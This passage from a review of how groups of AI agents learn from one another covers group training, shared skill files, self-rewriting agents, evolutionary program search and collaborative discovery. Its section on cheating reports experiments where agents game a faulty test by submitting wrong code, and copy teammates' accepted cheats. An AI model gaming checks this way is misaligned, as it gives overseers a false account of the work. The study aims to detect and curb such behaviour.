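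GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 also compared the model's work on three new research tasks, and their verdicts were not used in training. They preferred the trained model to the original 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model's own verdicts also agreed with theirs more often, rising from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. That is surprising for a model that supervises itself, since the training data contained only examples of doing the tasks and none of judging them. But the comparison covered only three tasks, and the outside judges may share some of the model's preferences. GPT-5.5 was also not fully independent, since it wrote both these tasks and the training tasks.

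Lee and colleagues also asked whether a student learns more from the records of groups than from those of single agents. A student trained on 28.8 million tokens from groups beat the base model in 68.3% of verdicts, while one trained on 42 million tokens from single agents did so in 64.0%. Lee and colleagues suggest that group records are easier to learn from because they separate two skills, dividing up a job and carrying out a small part of it. A simpler explanation is that the groups had done better work. The outside judges preferred the groups' work 85% of the time, and the groups had written about 2.4 times as many tokens to produce it. The comparison covered only five tasks, four of which the students had trained on.

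The model mainly learned the habit of working as a group. When the prompt contained no plan, the main agent handed work to a sub-agent in one of 110 runs before training, 48 after one cycle and 87 after two. In 83 of the runs after the second cycle, one sub-agent picked up code that another had written. The weights now encoded the organisation that the prompt had previously supplied, but the model still used several agents to do the work.

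*Debate, Train, Evolve* (2025) aims to produce a single model that doesn't need the group. Copies of a model debate, and reinforcement learning then trains one model towards the answers the debates settle on, without an answer key. Experiments by Subramaniam and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much of the benefit of debate such a model can gain. On the competition problems, a Phi-3 model trained on the results of debates scored 50.2% when it answered alone. The untrained model scored 45.6% alone and 53.4% in debate, so the trained model gained about three fifths of the benefit of debating. For the other three base models, the share was between about a quarter and two fifths. On school-level problems, GPT-3.5 gained nothing, scoring 75.6% before training and 75.0% after. The standard errors are too large for these shares to be exact, but a model that gets half the benefit of a debate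 from a single answer could still be preferable to running the debate.

Training one model for several roles can also reduce performance. In the SiriuS experiments with GPT-3.5, a single model trained on the work of all the roles scored 70.4% on the biomedical questions, compared with 74.2% for separately trained models and 71.8% for the untrained group. In the maze, an agent trained in a team did 8.3 points worse alone than one trained alone, and some of what it had learned was useful only in a team.

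A single model can learn a group's methods, such as a way of solving a problem or testing code before handing it over, but training can't replace an advantage that comes from facts the members receive separately each time. The HiddenBench agents still performed poorly alone after five generations because each new decision came with new private facts. Training could teach the airline's programmer to check for date-line errors, but the programmer would still need the tester to run new code and report the results.

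## Learning from one another through shared notes, skills and code

The airline's tester can pass on what it finds without any training, simply by writing it down. Most agents that learn with frozen weights go through the same loop:

1. An agent attempts a task and keeps a record of what it did and how the task turned out.
2. It reflects on the record and writes a lesson, such as a rule or a procedure for a skill file.
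3. It stores the record, the lesson or both.
4. When a new task arrives, software retrieves the stored items that look most relevant.
5. An agent works on the task with those items in its prompt, which produces the next record.

In a group, the agent that reuses a lesson need not be the one that wrote it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, separate the two kinds of stored item. If M is the store of records, S the store of lessons and B the limit on how much an agent can take in, the prompt for a new task contains

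C = R(task, M ∪ S, B)

where R is the retrieval rule. Suppose the site books a flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo a day early. That fact belongs in M. The rule "add a day when a flight crosses the date line" belongs in S, and it is an inference that may be wrong. It works for flights to Tokyo and fails for flights back.

Systems also differ in how widely they share a lesson. *EvoTeam* (2026) stores lessons about who should be on a team, how its members should interact, and how each agent should do its job. An agent that joins another team keeps its own skills but not the old team's rules of interaction. Few lessons are tested before use. In *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026), the system undoes a change to the whole team if the change clearly hurts results on held-out tasks, but it has no such check for the changes agents make to their own prompts or the memos they write about teammates.

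### Measuring what copying adds

A group that shares its lessons may improve only because several agents are searching at once. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, designed a measure that rules out this explanation. Each agent works on its own tasks and earns a reward only for those. In every round it can improve its own procedure, copy a peer's or do neither, and then it acts. All of this comes out of one token budget.

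Let J(C) be the average expected reward of the procedures the agents are using once the whole population has spent C tokens. The social advantage at matched cost is

ΔJ(C) = J_social(C) − J_solo(C)

The solo agents are equal in number but can't see one another. If, after 10 million tokens, five agents that can copy reach 62% and five solo agents reach 60%, the social advantage at that token count is two percentage points. The agent that discovers a procedure uses tokens to search for it, while those that copy it use tokens only for copying.

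Reward per token is a weaker measure, because a population can raise it just by stopping its search once progress slows. Jha and colleagues therefore use the term "recursive social improvement" only when ΔJ(C) is positive and agents revise skills that their peers have already revised.

### Twenty-five slot machines

Their first experiment used a 25-armed bandit, which works like a row of 25 slot machines with different average payouts. Ten agents each pulled one arm per round for 100 rounds. Before pulling, an agent could look up which arm a peer had pulled last and what it had paid.

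To confirm that looking was worthwhile, the researchers first tried simple programs in place of language models. A standard rule, called upper confidence bound or UCB, pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payout so far + c√(ln t / n)

where t is the total number of pulls, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and c sets how strongly the rule favours arms it has rarely tried. The social version applies the rule twice, first to choose between learning alone and watching a particular peer, and then to choose an arm. It earned 25.7 more than the solo version over the 100 rounds, or about 0.26 per round, mostly because it found good arms sooner.

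Three language models in the same environment did not benefit:

| Model | Social advantage at equal tokens | Change in total reward | Change in reward per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | +0.14 ± 0.33 | +1.5% | −29.6% |
| Ministral-3-14B | +0.37 ± 0.34 | +4.0% | −41.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −1.24 ± 0.45 | −20.7% | −51.9% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-OSS's drop in reward per token is statistically significant. Qwen and Ministral received about as much reward as before but used more tokens.

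In 93% of cases where a GPT-OSS agent copied a peer, the new arm had a higher average payout than the best one the agent had found alone. But once agents could see a good arm, they converged on it and stopped trying others. Some also used so many tokens deciding whether and whom to copy that they had none left to pull an arm. Qwen agents completed a pull in 81% of rounds when they could see their peers, compared with 98% when they couldn't.

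Jha and colleagues tried to fix each problem separately. Reserving half of every agent's tokens for the pull raised Qwen's completion rate by 19.5 points. In another version, they blocked copying on a random 15% of turns and made the agent pull an arm it had never tried or seen, which led GPT-OSS agents to try more arms. Neither change made social learners reliably better than solo learners under the same rules. The agents still seem to have trouble weighing what peers have found against what they have learned themselves, which the simple program did well.

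### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a situation in which copying pays for each individual and yet leaves the population no better off. Suppose that using the right procedure earns 1 and working it out alone costs 0.3, so an independent learner nets 0.7. Copying is free, and each copier takes the procedure of a random agent from the round before. In one round out of ten, conditions change and old procedures become worthless. If a share p of the agents copies, a copier's procedure is up to date with probability

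0.9(1 − p) / (1 − 0.9p)

A lone copier among independent learners therefore nets 0.9. When half the agents copy, many of them copy outdated procedures from other copiers, and a copier nets 0.82. That is still more than the 0.7 an independent learner nets, so copying spreads until about 74% of the agents do it. At that point copiers also net 0.7, so the agents do no better than if nobody had copied.

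The payouts in the bandit task never changed, so copied knowledge could not go out of date. The population missed out on better arms that nobody tried.

The paradox assumes that agents choose for themselves. An operator who runs the whole group can order some members to keep searching, and the forced exploration in the bandit was a mild form of this. It widened the search, but the agents still needed to use the results well. Copying can help when learners do it selectively. Jha and colleagues note that the strongest entries in a well-known tournament of learning strategies, published in 2010, relied heavily on copying.

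### Copying and revising skill files

In their second experiment, Jha and colleagues let agents write, revise and exchange skill files, which can be improved, unlike the arms of a bandit. The agents worked on IFBench, a test in which each answer must satisfy several constraints that a program can check. Populations of five agents learned for 49 rounds on the same 100 examples. In each round, an agent could revise a skill, test one more thoroughly or leave its library unchanged. Social agents could also copy the skill a peer had just used. The score is the share of answers to 200 new questions that met every constraint.

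| | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Social advantage at equal tokens, in points | +0.14 ± 0.35 | +0.98 ± 0.85 |
| Average lead over solo agents during learning | +0.19 ± 0.59 | +1.31 ± 0.61 |
| Lead at the end | −0.58 ± 0.88 | +0.95 ± 1.15 |
| Rounds spent copying | 36% | 8% |

Sharing skills gave neither model's agents a clear advantage over working alone at equal cost. GLM agents found useful skills sooner when they could see their peers' work, but the solo agents had nearly caught up by the end. GPT-OSS agents used a third fewer learning tokens by copying skills from peers instead of revising their own. Part of that saving came from the experiment's design, which required running every new revision, but not copied skills, on all 100 examples.

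Skills passed from agent to agent and improved. At the end, 83% of the GPT-OSS skills and 57% of the GLM skills had gone through at least one cycle in which one agent revised a skill, another copied it, and an agent revised it again. But the population's search had narrowed. Jha and colleagues traced each final skill back to the first revision it descended from. In a typical GPT-OSS population, all five skills came from a single first revision, whereas solo agents ended with almost five lines of descent. With GLM, populations ended with 2.3 lines and solo agents with 5.

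When the researchers gave each GLM agent exactly four chances to copy, agents that spread them over the whole run finished 2.4 points above agents that used them all in the first ten rounds, and 3.0 points above solo agents. Early in the run, peers often had only the file that everyone had started with.

Simple rules for deciding when to copy also did fairly well. With either an adaptive or a random rule, agents used 76% to 78% fewer tokens than solo agents that searched with the same software throughout, and their final accuracy was within about one point. With GLM, even the random rule led by 1.6 points at equal token use. The models' own decisions about copying therefore seem to be more of a problem than copying itself.

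The experiment also lacked the varied experience of a working group. All five agents practised on the same examples, so copying a skill could spare an agent the search for it but couldn't provide evidence from tasks that agent had never seen. The airline's tester and programmer do different jobs, so they have more to tell each other. Jha and colleagues tested only two models on this one benchmark, so a group with more varied work might do better.

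### A shared world and a shared target

SwarmWorld, an August 2026 study by Pal, Wang and Buehler at MIT, produced a more favourable result. According to *SwarmWorld* (2026), a glossary entry by the technology institute Envisioning, hundreds of identical agents move around a simulated landscape, collect materials, build devices and write the programs that control them. The researchers then remove the agents, and a simulator tests whether the devices keep working under disturbances the agents never saw, so the agents' opinions of their own work don't affect the score.

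Without being assigned roles, some agents became explorers and others became builders, caretakers or coordinators. They reused one another's technology mostly after coming across a finished device, and less often after another agent told them about it. The connected societies built a broader and more resilient range of technology than the best of several isolated searches, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest device.

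Downes (2026), a writer on education technology, quotes the study's conclusion that its results support "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining a whole set of technologies, and less when the aim was to make one record-breaking object. This fits the skill-file results, where every agent was looking for one good procedure for the same kind of task. An airline's booking site is closer to the first case, because its calendar, payments and refunds have to keep working together for years.

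Keeping a history does not guarantee that a group will learn from it. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared people and language models in a number game. Each player submits a number, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. Players can't talk or see one another's choices. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low and, in half the games, by how much.

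Each of 18 groups, with 2 to 17 players, played ten games. Human groups needed about 0.9 fewer rounds with each successive game when they got the simpler feedback, and about 0.6 fewer when they got exact feedback. The number of rounds the model groups needed stayed mostly flat. One model group, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, needed about 0.9 more rounds with each successive game when it got exact feedback, although every agent had the results of all earlier rounds in its prompt.

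The models tended to overcorrect. For example, if the total is 30 too low and each of three players adds 30, the next total is 60 too high. On average, human groups corrected about 77% of the error in the following round, while model groups corrected about 139%. In the largest groups, 19% of human players kept the same number for an entire game with exact feedback, which gave the others fewer changes to adjust to, but no model ever did this.

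Models with flat learning curves sometimes still performed well. When DeepSeek-V3 reasoned before answering, it solved the simpler games in small groups in 6.7 rounds on average, compared with 9.3 for people. All the models are also well behind today's best. Maini and colleagues later used reinforcement learning to make a small Qwen model change its number less often, so training can change at least this habit.

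### Agents that rewrite their own code

A coding agent can also improve the program that surrounds its model, including its tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced a widely used way to do this. The system maintains an archive of agents, picks one as a parent, has it modify its own code, and keeps the result if it is good enough. Each child therefore inherits working code from its parent. The agents can't change the procedure that picks parents and maintains the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a successor called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides the search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

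In the original design, separate branches of the family tree never exchange anything. A useful tool that appears in one branch dies out if the branch does. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, removed that barrier. They chose two parents at a time, using the score

α√(novelty)

where α is the share of tasks an agent solves and novelty measures how much its pattern of successes differs from those of the four agents most like it. An agent with α = 0.5 and a novelty of 0.09 scores 0.15, which puts it ahead of one with α = 0.6 and a novelty of 0.04, at 0.12. Each parent then reads both parents' past code changes, along with an attempt at a task that each had failed, the log of that attempt and its result. With this shared experience, each writes an improved version of itself.

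Both methods produced the same number of agents at about the same cost. The results favoured sharing:

| Benchmark | Separate branches | Shared experience |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 56.7% | 71.0% |
| Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 68.3% | 88.3% |

The best agent with sharing had eight of the nine tools that contributed most to the improvement. The best agent without sharing had five, and the other four appeared in branches it could not learn from.

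The software-repair scores are not fully comparable because the two agents seem to have been tested on different sets of tasks. A score of 56.7% matches 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of the benchmark's 500, while 71.0% matches 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The third-best agent under sharing scored 63.3%, apparently on the same 60 tasks as the agent that scored 56.7%, so sharing probably helped, but by an uncertain amount. The lead on Polyglot is firmer because both scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 60, 53 and 41.

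Sharing also doesn't explain the whole rise from 20% to 71% on software repair, because Weng and colleagues replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, in both methods.

The improved code carried over to other base models. The best agent beat the starting agent on every other GPT and Claude model the researchers tried. Most of the useful changes were to tools and workflow, which any competent model can use. This is an advantage over changes to the weights, which a group loses when it moves to a new model.

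### Teams that reorganise themselves

In *Evolving Agent Teams* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026), a supervisor agent reorganises the team whenever progress stalls. It reads the records, works out what went wrong, and designs a new team with different roles. Each new team inherits the code, a document of lessons and the history of earlier teams.

Their main example was a kernel, a small program that runs one part of a DeepSeek model on a graphics chip. Speed is easy to measure, so the agents could reliably tell whether a change helped. On the same budget, a single Claude agent's kernel ran at 0.51 times the speed of an expert-written one, and the evolving team's ran at about 0.74 times. With a larger budget, the team's kernel ran at 1.21 times the speed of the expert's. The single agent repeatedly failed to get the fastest method working and settled for refining an easier one.

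A group can record a lesson without acting on it. In one episode, the fourth team recommended a way around the main obstacle in its own report but not in the shared document, and the next three teams ignored it. The supervisor noticed, assigned a new agent to combine all earlier findings into one plan, and required later teams to read the plan. The recommended method then passed its first test.

It is less certain how much reorganising contributed. A fixed team of four reached only 0.31, but Cao and colleagues ran it only once, and elsewhere in the paper they report 0.55 for a fixed team. The equal-budget scores for the evolving team and the single agent are each the better of two runs. A tougher comparison would split the team's budget among many independent agents and keep the best result.

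Cao and colleagues later gave the same supervisor instructions to newer Claude models, which set records on other chips and in simulated robotics. This is good evidence that the method works with other base models. It doesn't show that one team's lessons would help a team built on another model, though the code from the shared-experience experiment did help one.

### Errors that survive deletion

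Any method of sharing good lessons can also spread bad ones. For example, suppose the programmer follows the rule that adds a day whenever a flight crosses the date line. On an eastbound return flight from Tokyo, the program should subtract a day instead, but no test covers that case, so the release is recorded as successful. Even if someone later deletes the rule, an agent that studies the record may infer it again.

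Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction:

old lesson → new attempt → stored record → new lesson

They tested it in single agents that did household tasks in a text-based world, shopped online or carried out simple science experiments. Three models each went through ten rounds of learning. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and task, success on new tasks was:

| What the agent keeps between tasks | Success |
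|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% |
| Lessons only | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records only | 53.5% |
| Records, with fresh lessons for each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory in the paper was better on average than no memory, despite the paper's title. But storing lessons alongside the records was worse than storing the records alone.

The last row shows the remedy, which Wang and colleagues call Anti-Persistence. For each new task, the agent retrieves records of similar ones and either uses them as they are or writes temporary guidance. The guidance may describe actions that worked, a higher-level plan or mistakes to avoid. The agent chooses between these options using a rule similar to the bandit program's, based on what has worked for similar tasks. After the task, it discards the guidance and keeps only the new record. Anti-Persistence also needed the fewest model calls on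 average, partly because good guidance shortened some tasks.

A more direct comparison changed only whether the agent stored its guidance afterwards. Storing it lowered success in all four settings. Llama-4-Scout's success rate fell from 54.7% to 26.7% on household tasks, while Qwen3-Coder-Next's fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Stronger models may write better guidance or be less likely to follow old guidance that doesn't apply.

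The evidence for the full cycle is weaker. Wang and colleagues marked lessons as suspect if agents did worse with them, and found that lessons descended from suspect ones were more often suspect themselves, by 55 percentage points in one setting. But harder tasks could produce the same pattern by making both the old and new lessons look bad. Discarding lessons doesn't fully break the cycle, because the records still contain actions that earlier lessons influenced.

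A group could spread such an error much faster than one agent could. In the typical GPT-OSS population, all five skills descended from one first revision, so any mistake in that revision could have reached every member. It is safer to test each lesson before storing it, as the robot procedure did with paired trials.

### How cheating spreads

An agent may also pass on a reward hack, a shortcut that relies on faulty checking to score well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*.

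Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required. In teams, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, where software marked code as accepted if it passed the tests.

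Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Among team members that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These were live teams, in which a problem that tempted one agent would probably tempt the next. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the record and varied one thing at a time:

- **Number of cheats.** One accepted cheat, where there had been none, raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.
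- **The label.** When a line in the record stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.
- **A reviewer.** An AI reviewer that read the code rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Even so, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too.
- **The author.** All 84 agents copied a cheat that appeared as a teammate's work, and 72 of 84 copied the same cheat when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

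Teammates were not the only influence. Agents also cheated more when their instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that read this sentence, 30 (44%) cheated without any cheat to copy, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. A teammate's accepted cheat seems both to suggest that cheating is allowed and to show how to do it. The effect of the labels supports the first explanation, and the copying of rejected cheats supports the second.

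The habit of cheating could persist after the problem that started it. Vaid gave agents a second problem in the same conversation, this time with an empty record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose record had been empty both times. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated, close to the 32%. In this case, notes passed on the habit much less than the conversation did.

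Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the latest unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, when honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this cheating came from seeing honest neighbours fail. In a separate test, seeing such failures raised cheating from 0% to 14% without any cheat to copy. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the problem.

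Whether agents cheated also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Since about four fifths of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, the 94% figure describes that model in this set-up rather than AI agents in general.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no label and 82% if the record marked the cheat as accepted. In another test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before it is accepted. For the airline, this would mean keeping new code out of the shared library until it passes date-line tests that the programmer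 has never seen.

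## Large groups searching for new results

When a group sets a record or proves an open theorem, the answer can't have come from its training data, and a program can often confirm the result. This makes discovery a favourable setting for showing that a group can go beyond its base model. But independent agents also benefit from a reliable check, so the group has to beat the best of n independent runs (best@n). When a run can only succeed or fail, best@n is the same as pass@n.

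### Evolving a population of programs

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by something like natural selection. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, which runs a program and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats this loop, with many copies running at once:

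1. Pick a parent program from a database of earlier ones, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. Put these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. Have a language model propose a change to the parent's code.
4. Run the changed program on easy tests, and on harder ones only if it does well.
5. Store the new program and its scores in the database.

The database favours high-scoring programs but also keeps some that differ from them, since an approach that scores lower early on may lead to better results later. The model's weights never change. AlphaEvolve is a group only in a loose sense, because its thousands of brief calls to the model build on each other only through the database, without any conversation.

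AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (square tables of numbers). The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice gives 7 × 7 = 49 for the 4×4 case. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48 for matrices of complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. It found the method by evolving a search program through 15 successive changes. On more than 50 other open problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

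### What selection contributes

Novikov and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. In one version, the model always received the original program instead of its improved descendants, so the version resembles a set of independent attempts with the same computing budget and evaluator. It did clearly worse than the full system on both tasks tested, the matrix problem and the kissing number problem (how many equal spheres can touch a central one). On the matrix problem, results also got worse when the researchers used only a small model, left out background information or let the system change only one function.

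So attempts do better when they build on earlier ones. The comparison doesn't show whether this requires a group, because the stripped-down version couldn't build even on its own last attempt. A single agent that kept revising one program would be a stronger baseline.

The evaluator seems to help mainly by deciding which programs the model sees. *DeltaEvolve* (2026) compares two altered versions of the loop, one that shows the model the best past programs without their scores and one that shows it random past programs with their scores. Performance collapsed with the random programs. The model can see the method in a good program, but it cannot learn from a score why a program is good.

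The loop does not depend on one company's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source version that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. But the more elaborate parts of such systems may add little. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that simple methods do about as well in several domains, and attributes some apparent gains to domain knowledge that people built into the set-up.

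The search is also wasteful. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four such systems, each with 100 rounds of search. The winning program was typically only six changes away from the starting one on mathematical tasks and four on programming tasks, so most of the search went into branches that contributed nothing to the winner. About 30% of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, even though they had a complete record of their past programs.

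Some of the programs had also overfitted to the visible tests. Pelleriti and colleagues scored programs from 30 runs on hidden tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests, while another lost 1,610 even though its score on the visible tests had risen.

### Ten thousand agents and one theorem

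Agents that can write to each other have more ways to share a discovery. On EinsteinArena, an open platform for mathematical problems whose solutions are checked automatically, agents post results to a leaderboard and discuss them in a forum. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 these agents had produced 11 results better than any earlier human or AI solution.

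The most famous result from a group came in September 2026. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Since the 1930s, mathematicians had not known whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. This question was one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, as Quanta Magazine notes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that such a breakdown can happen in a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth force.

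OpenAI used an unreleased model that it describes as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message each other, and gave different groups different versions of the problem, so that some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others that they can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and verify it.

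People steered the work. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. Staff also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the other groups, including the one that succeeded. Partway through, OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version.

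The agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, so most of the writing was each agent's own work. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had solved a related problem with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies having seen their work before its release.

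OpenAI reports no run with a single agent, a smaller group, or 10,000 agents that could not communicate. The proof shows what the whole system could do, but not how much the group added to what an unusually strong model could do alone.

### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic compared a communicating group with independent agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. It gave the 45 agents in the group the same instructions, a computer each and a shared forum, and asked them to review one another's findings. A separate agent then decided which reported flaws were new and valid, so the final check was a model's judgement and not a proof. Anthropic assigned each independent agent a section of code to search.

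Running on Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 per flaw. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where Anthropic had told the independent agents to look. When counting only flaws in those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods similar in tokens used per flaw.

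The group's apparent threefold advantage thus came largely from where it searched. Its agents could search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, and they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Independent agents with the same freedom might have done some of this too, but Anthropic didn't test that.

Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets, so the group missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found, despite using four times as many tokens. This overlap can be used to estimate the total number of flaws, just as ecologists estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If half of the group's flaws (133) were in the core directories and the two searches were independent, the core held 133 × 21 / 12, or about 230, flaws. The true number is probably higher, since both searches tend to find the easy ones. Many flaws remained, which helps explain why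 the group kept finding new ones at a roughly constant rate. With Opus 4.8, a group working in the same way found only 41.

### Sharing progress or searching alone

*Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful comparison. Its teams consist of identical agents that have no leader or assigned roles and communicate through a shared folder. Before starting, each agent claims an approach that no other agent has taken. It posts its findings with evidence and adopts a teammate's approach only when that approach has produced a clearly better result. Even then, it should keep one variation of its own.

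Park and colleagues tested teams running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. Each game has between six and ten levels, and a team solves it if any member clears them all. Averaged over the games, the results were:

| Agents | Independent | Sharing | Independent agents needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
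| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

Communication also uses tokens, and a team of five used nearly twice as many as five independent agents. A fairer comparison is therefore with about ten independent agents, which the published success rates imply would solve about 3.9% of the games, half the team's score. This is some of the best evidence so far of a group beating pass@n at an equal token budget on a task where every member has access to the same information.

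However, two of the 25 games account for almost nine tenths of the five-agent team's advantage. In one of them, LP85, all 64 lone agents failed, while teams of five succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, a difference far too large to be luck. The figure of 33 is much less certain, because about half of the estimated score for 33 independent agents comes from two games that lone agents solved only once each in 64 attempts. One more or one fewer success would change the estimate considerably.

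Sharing also raised the typical member's score. On the benchmark's official measure, which rewards clearing levels in few moves, the average member of a team of five scored 8.9%. A lone agent averaged 3.8%, and the best of five independent agents scored 8.8%.

### Why shared progress can beat many separate attempts

Park and colleagues explain the advantage with a simple model. A task has several stages, a checker confirms each one, and Xᵢⱼ is the time agent i needs for stage j. Independent agents finish when the fastest of them has done every stage, while a team moves on as soon as anyone completes the current one:

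T_independent = min over agents of (sum over stages of Xᵢⱼ)

T_team = sum over stages of (min over agents of Xᵢⱼ)

One agent may need two hours for the first stage and ten for the second, while another needs nine and three. Each would take 12 hours alone, but they can finish in five hours if they share their progress.

The difference grows with the number of stages. Suppose a task has ten stages, each taking an agent one hour on average, with the chance of a breakthrough constant from minute to minute. A team of five sharing breakthroughs will almost certainly finish within five hours, while five independent agents have a 15% chance that at least one of them will. But if the teammates all follow the same idea after each breakthrough, they search like a single agent, and their chance drops to 3%. Sharing then makes them less likely to finish than working independently, which is why the rules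 call for each agent to keep its own variation.

Under these assumptions, though, the team is only faster. On average, its five agents need two hours, or ten hours of work in total, and one agent working alone also needs ten. One agent given five times as long would do exactly as well as the team.

The experiments suggest that real agents gain something more. On LP85 and another game where communication had helped, Park and colleagues gave a lone agent five times the usual number of moves. It never solved the second game, which teams solved in 15% of trials, and its success rate on LP85 was at most 10% on every level. A lone agent may stay stuck on a wrong theory of the rules however many moves it has, while a team is more likely to include an agent with a better theory. Five agents that shared one agent's usual number of moves did worse than the single agent.

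### New records, and a task where sharing didn't help

One of the longer tasks was to write a program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest rectangle. Twenty teams of three reached a best score of 0.945 within three hours. Sixty lone agents, with the same total working time, reached 0.883, and the previous record was 0.894. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing each piece where it touched the most occupied squares, but its version was slow and barely improved the score. A second agent rebuilt it from the first agent's description and made it fast enough to be useful. A third extended the rule to count contact with the walls.

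In another task, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits with at least 99.4% accuracy. They reached 1,957 bytes, while the best of four independent agents reached 3,160. Late in the run, one agent had a 1,993-byte version, which was too large to win because the team already had one at 1,970. The agent combined its design with a teammate's, and the result led to the final record. The best human version that Park and colleagues knew of takes 2,461 bytes, but they made it themselves by compressing an open-source model, so it may not be a demanding target.

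In both tasks the comparison is between best runs, which suits a search for records but is weak evidence of how a typical team performs. Park and colleagues also point to Anthropic's attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The key idea for the attack came from an exchange between two agents.

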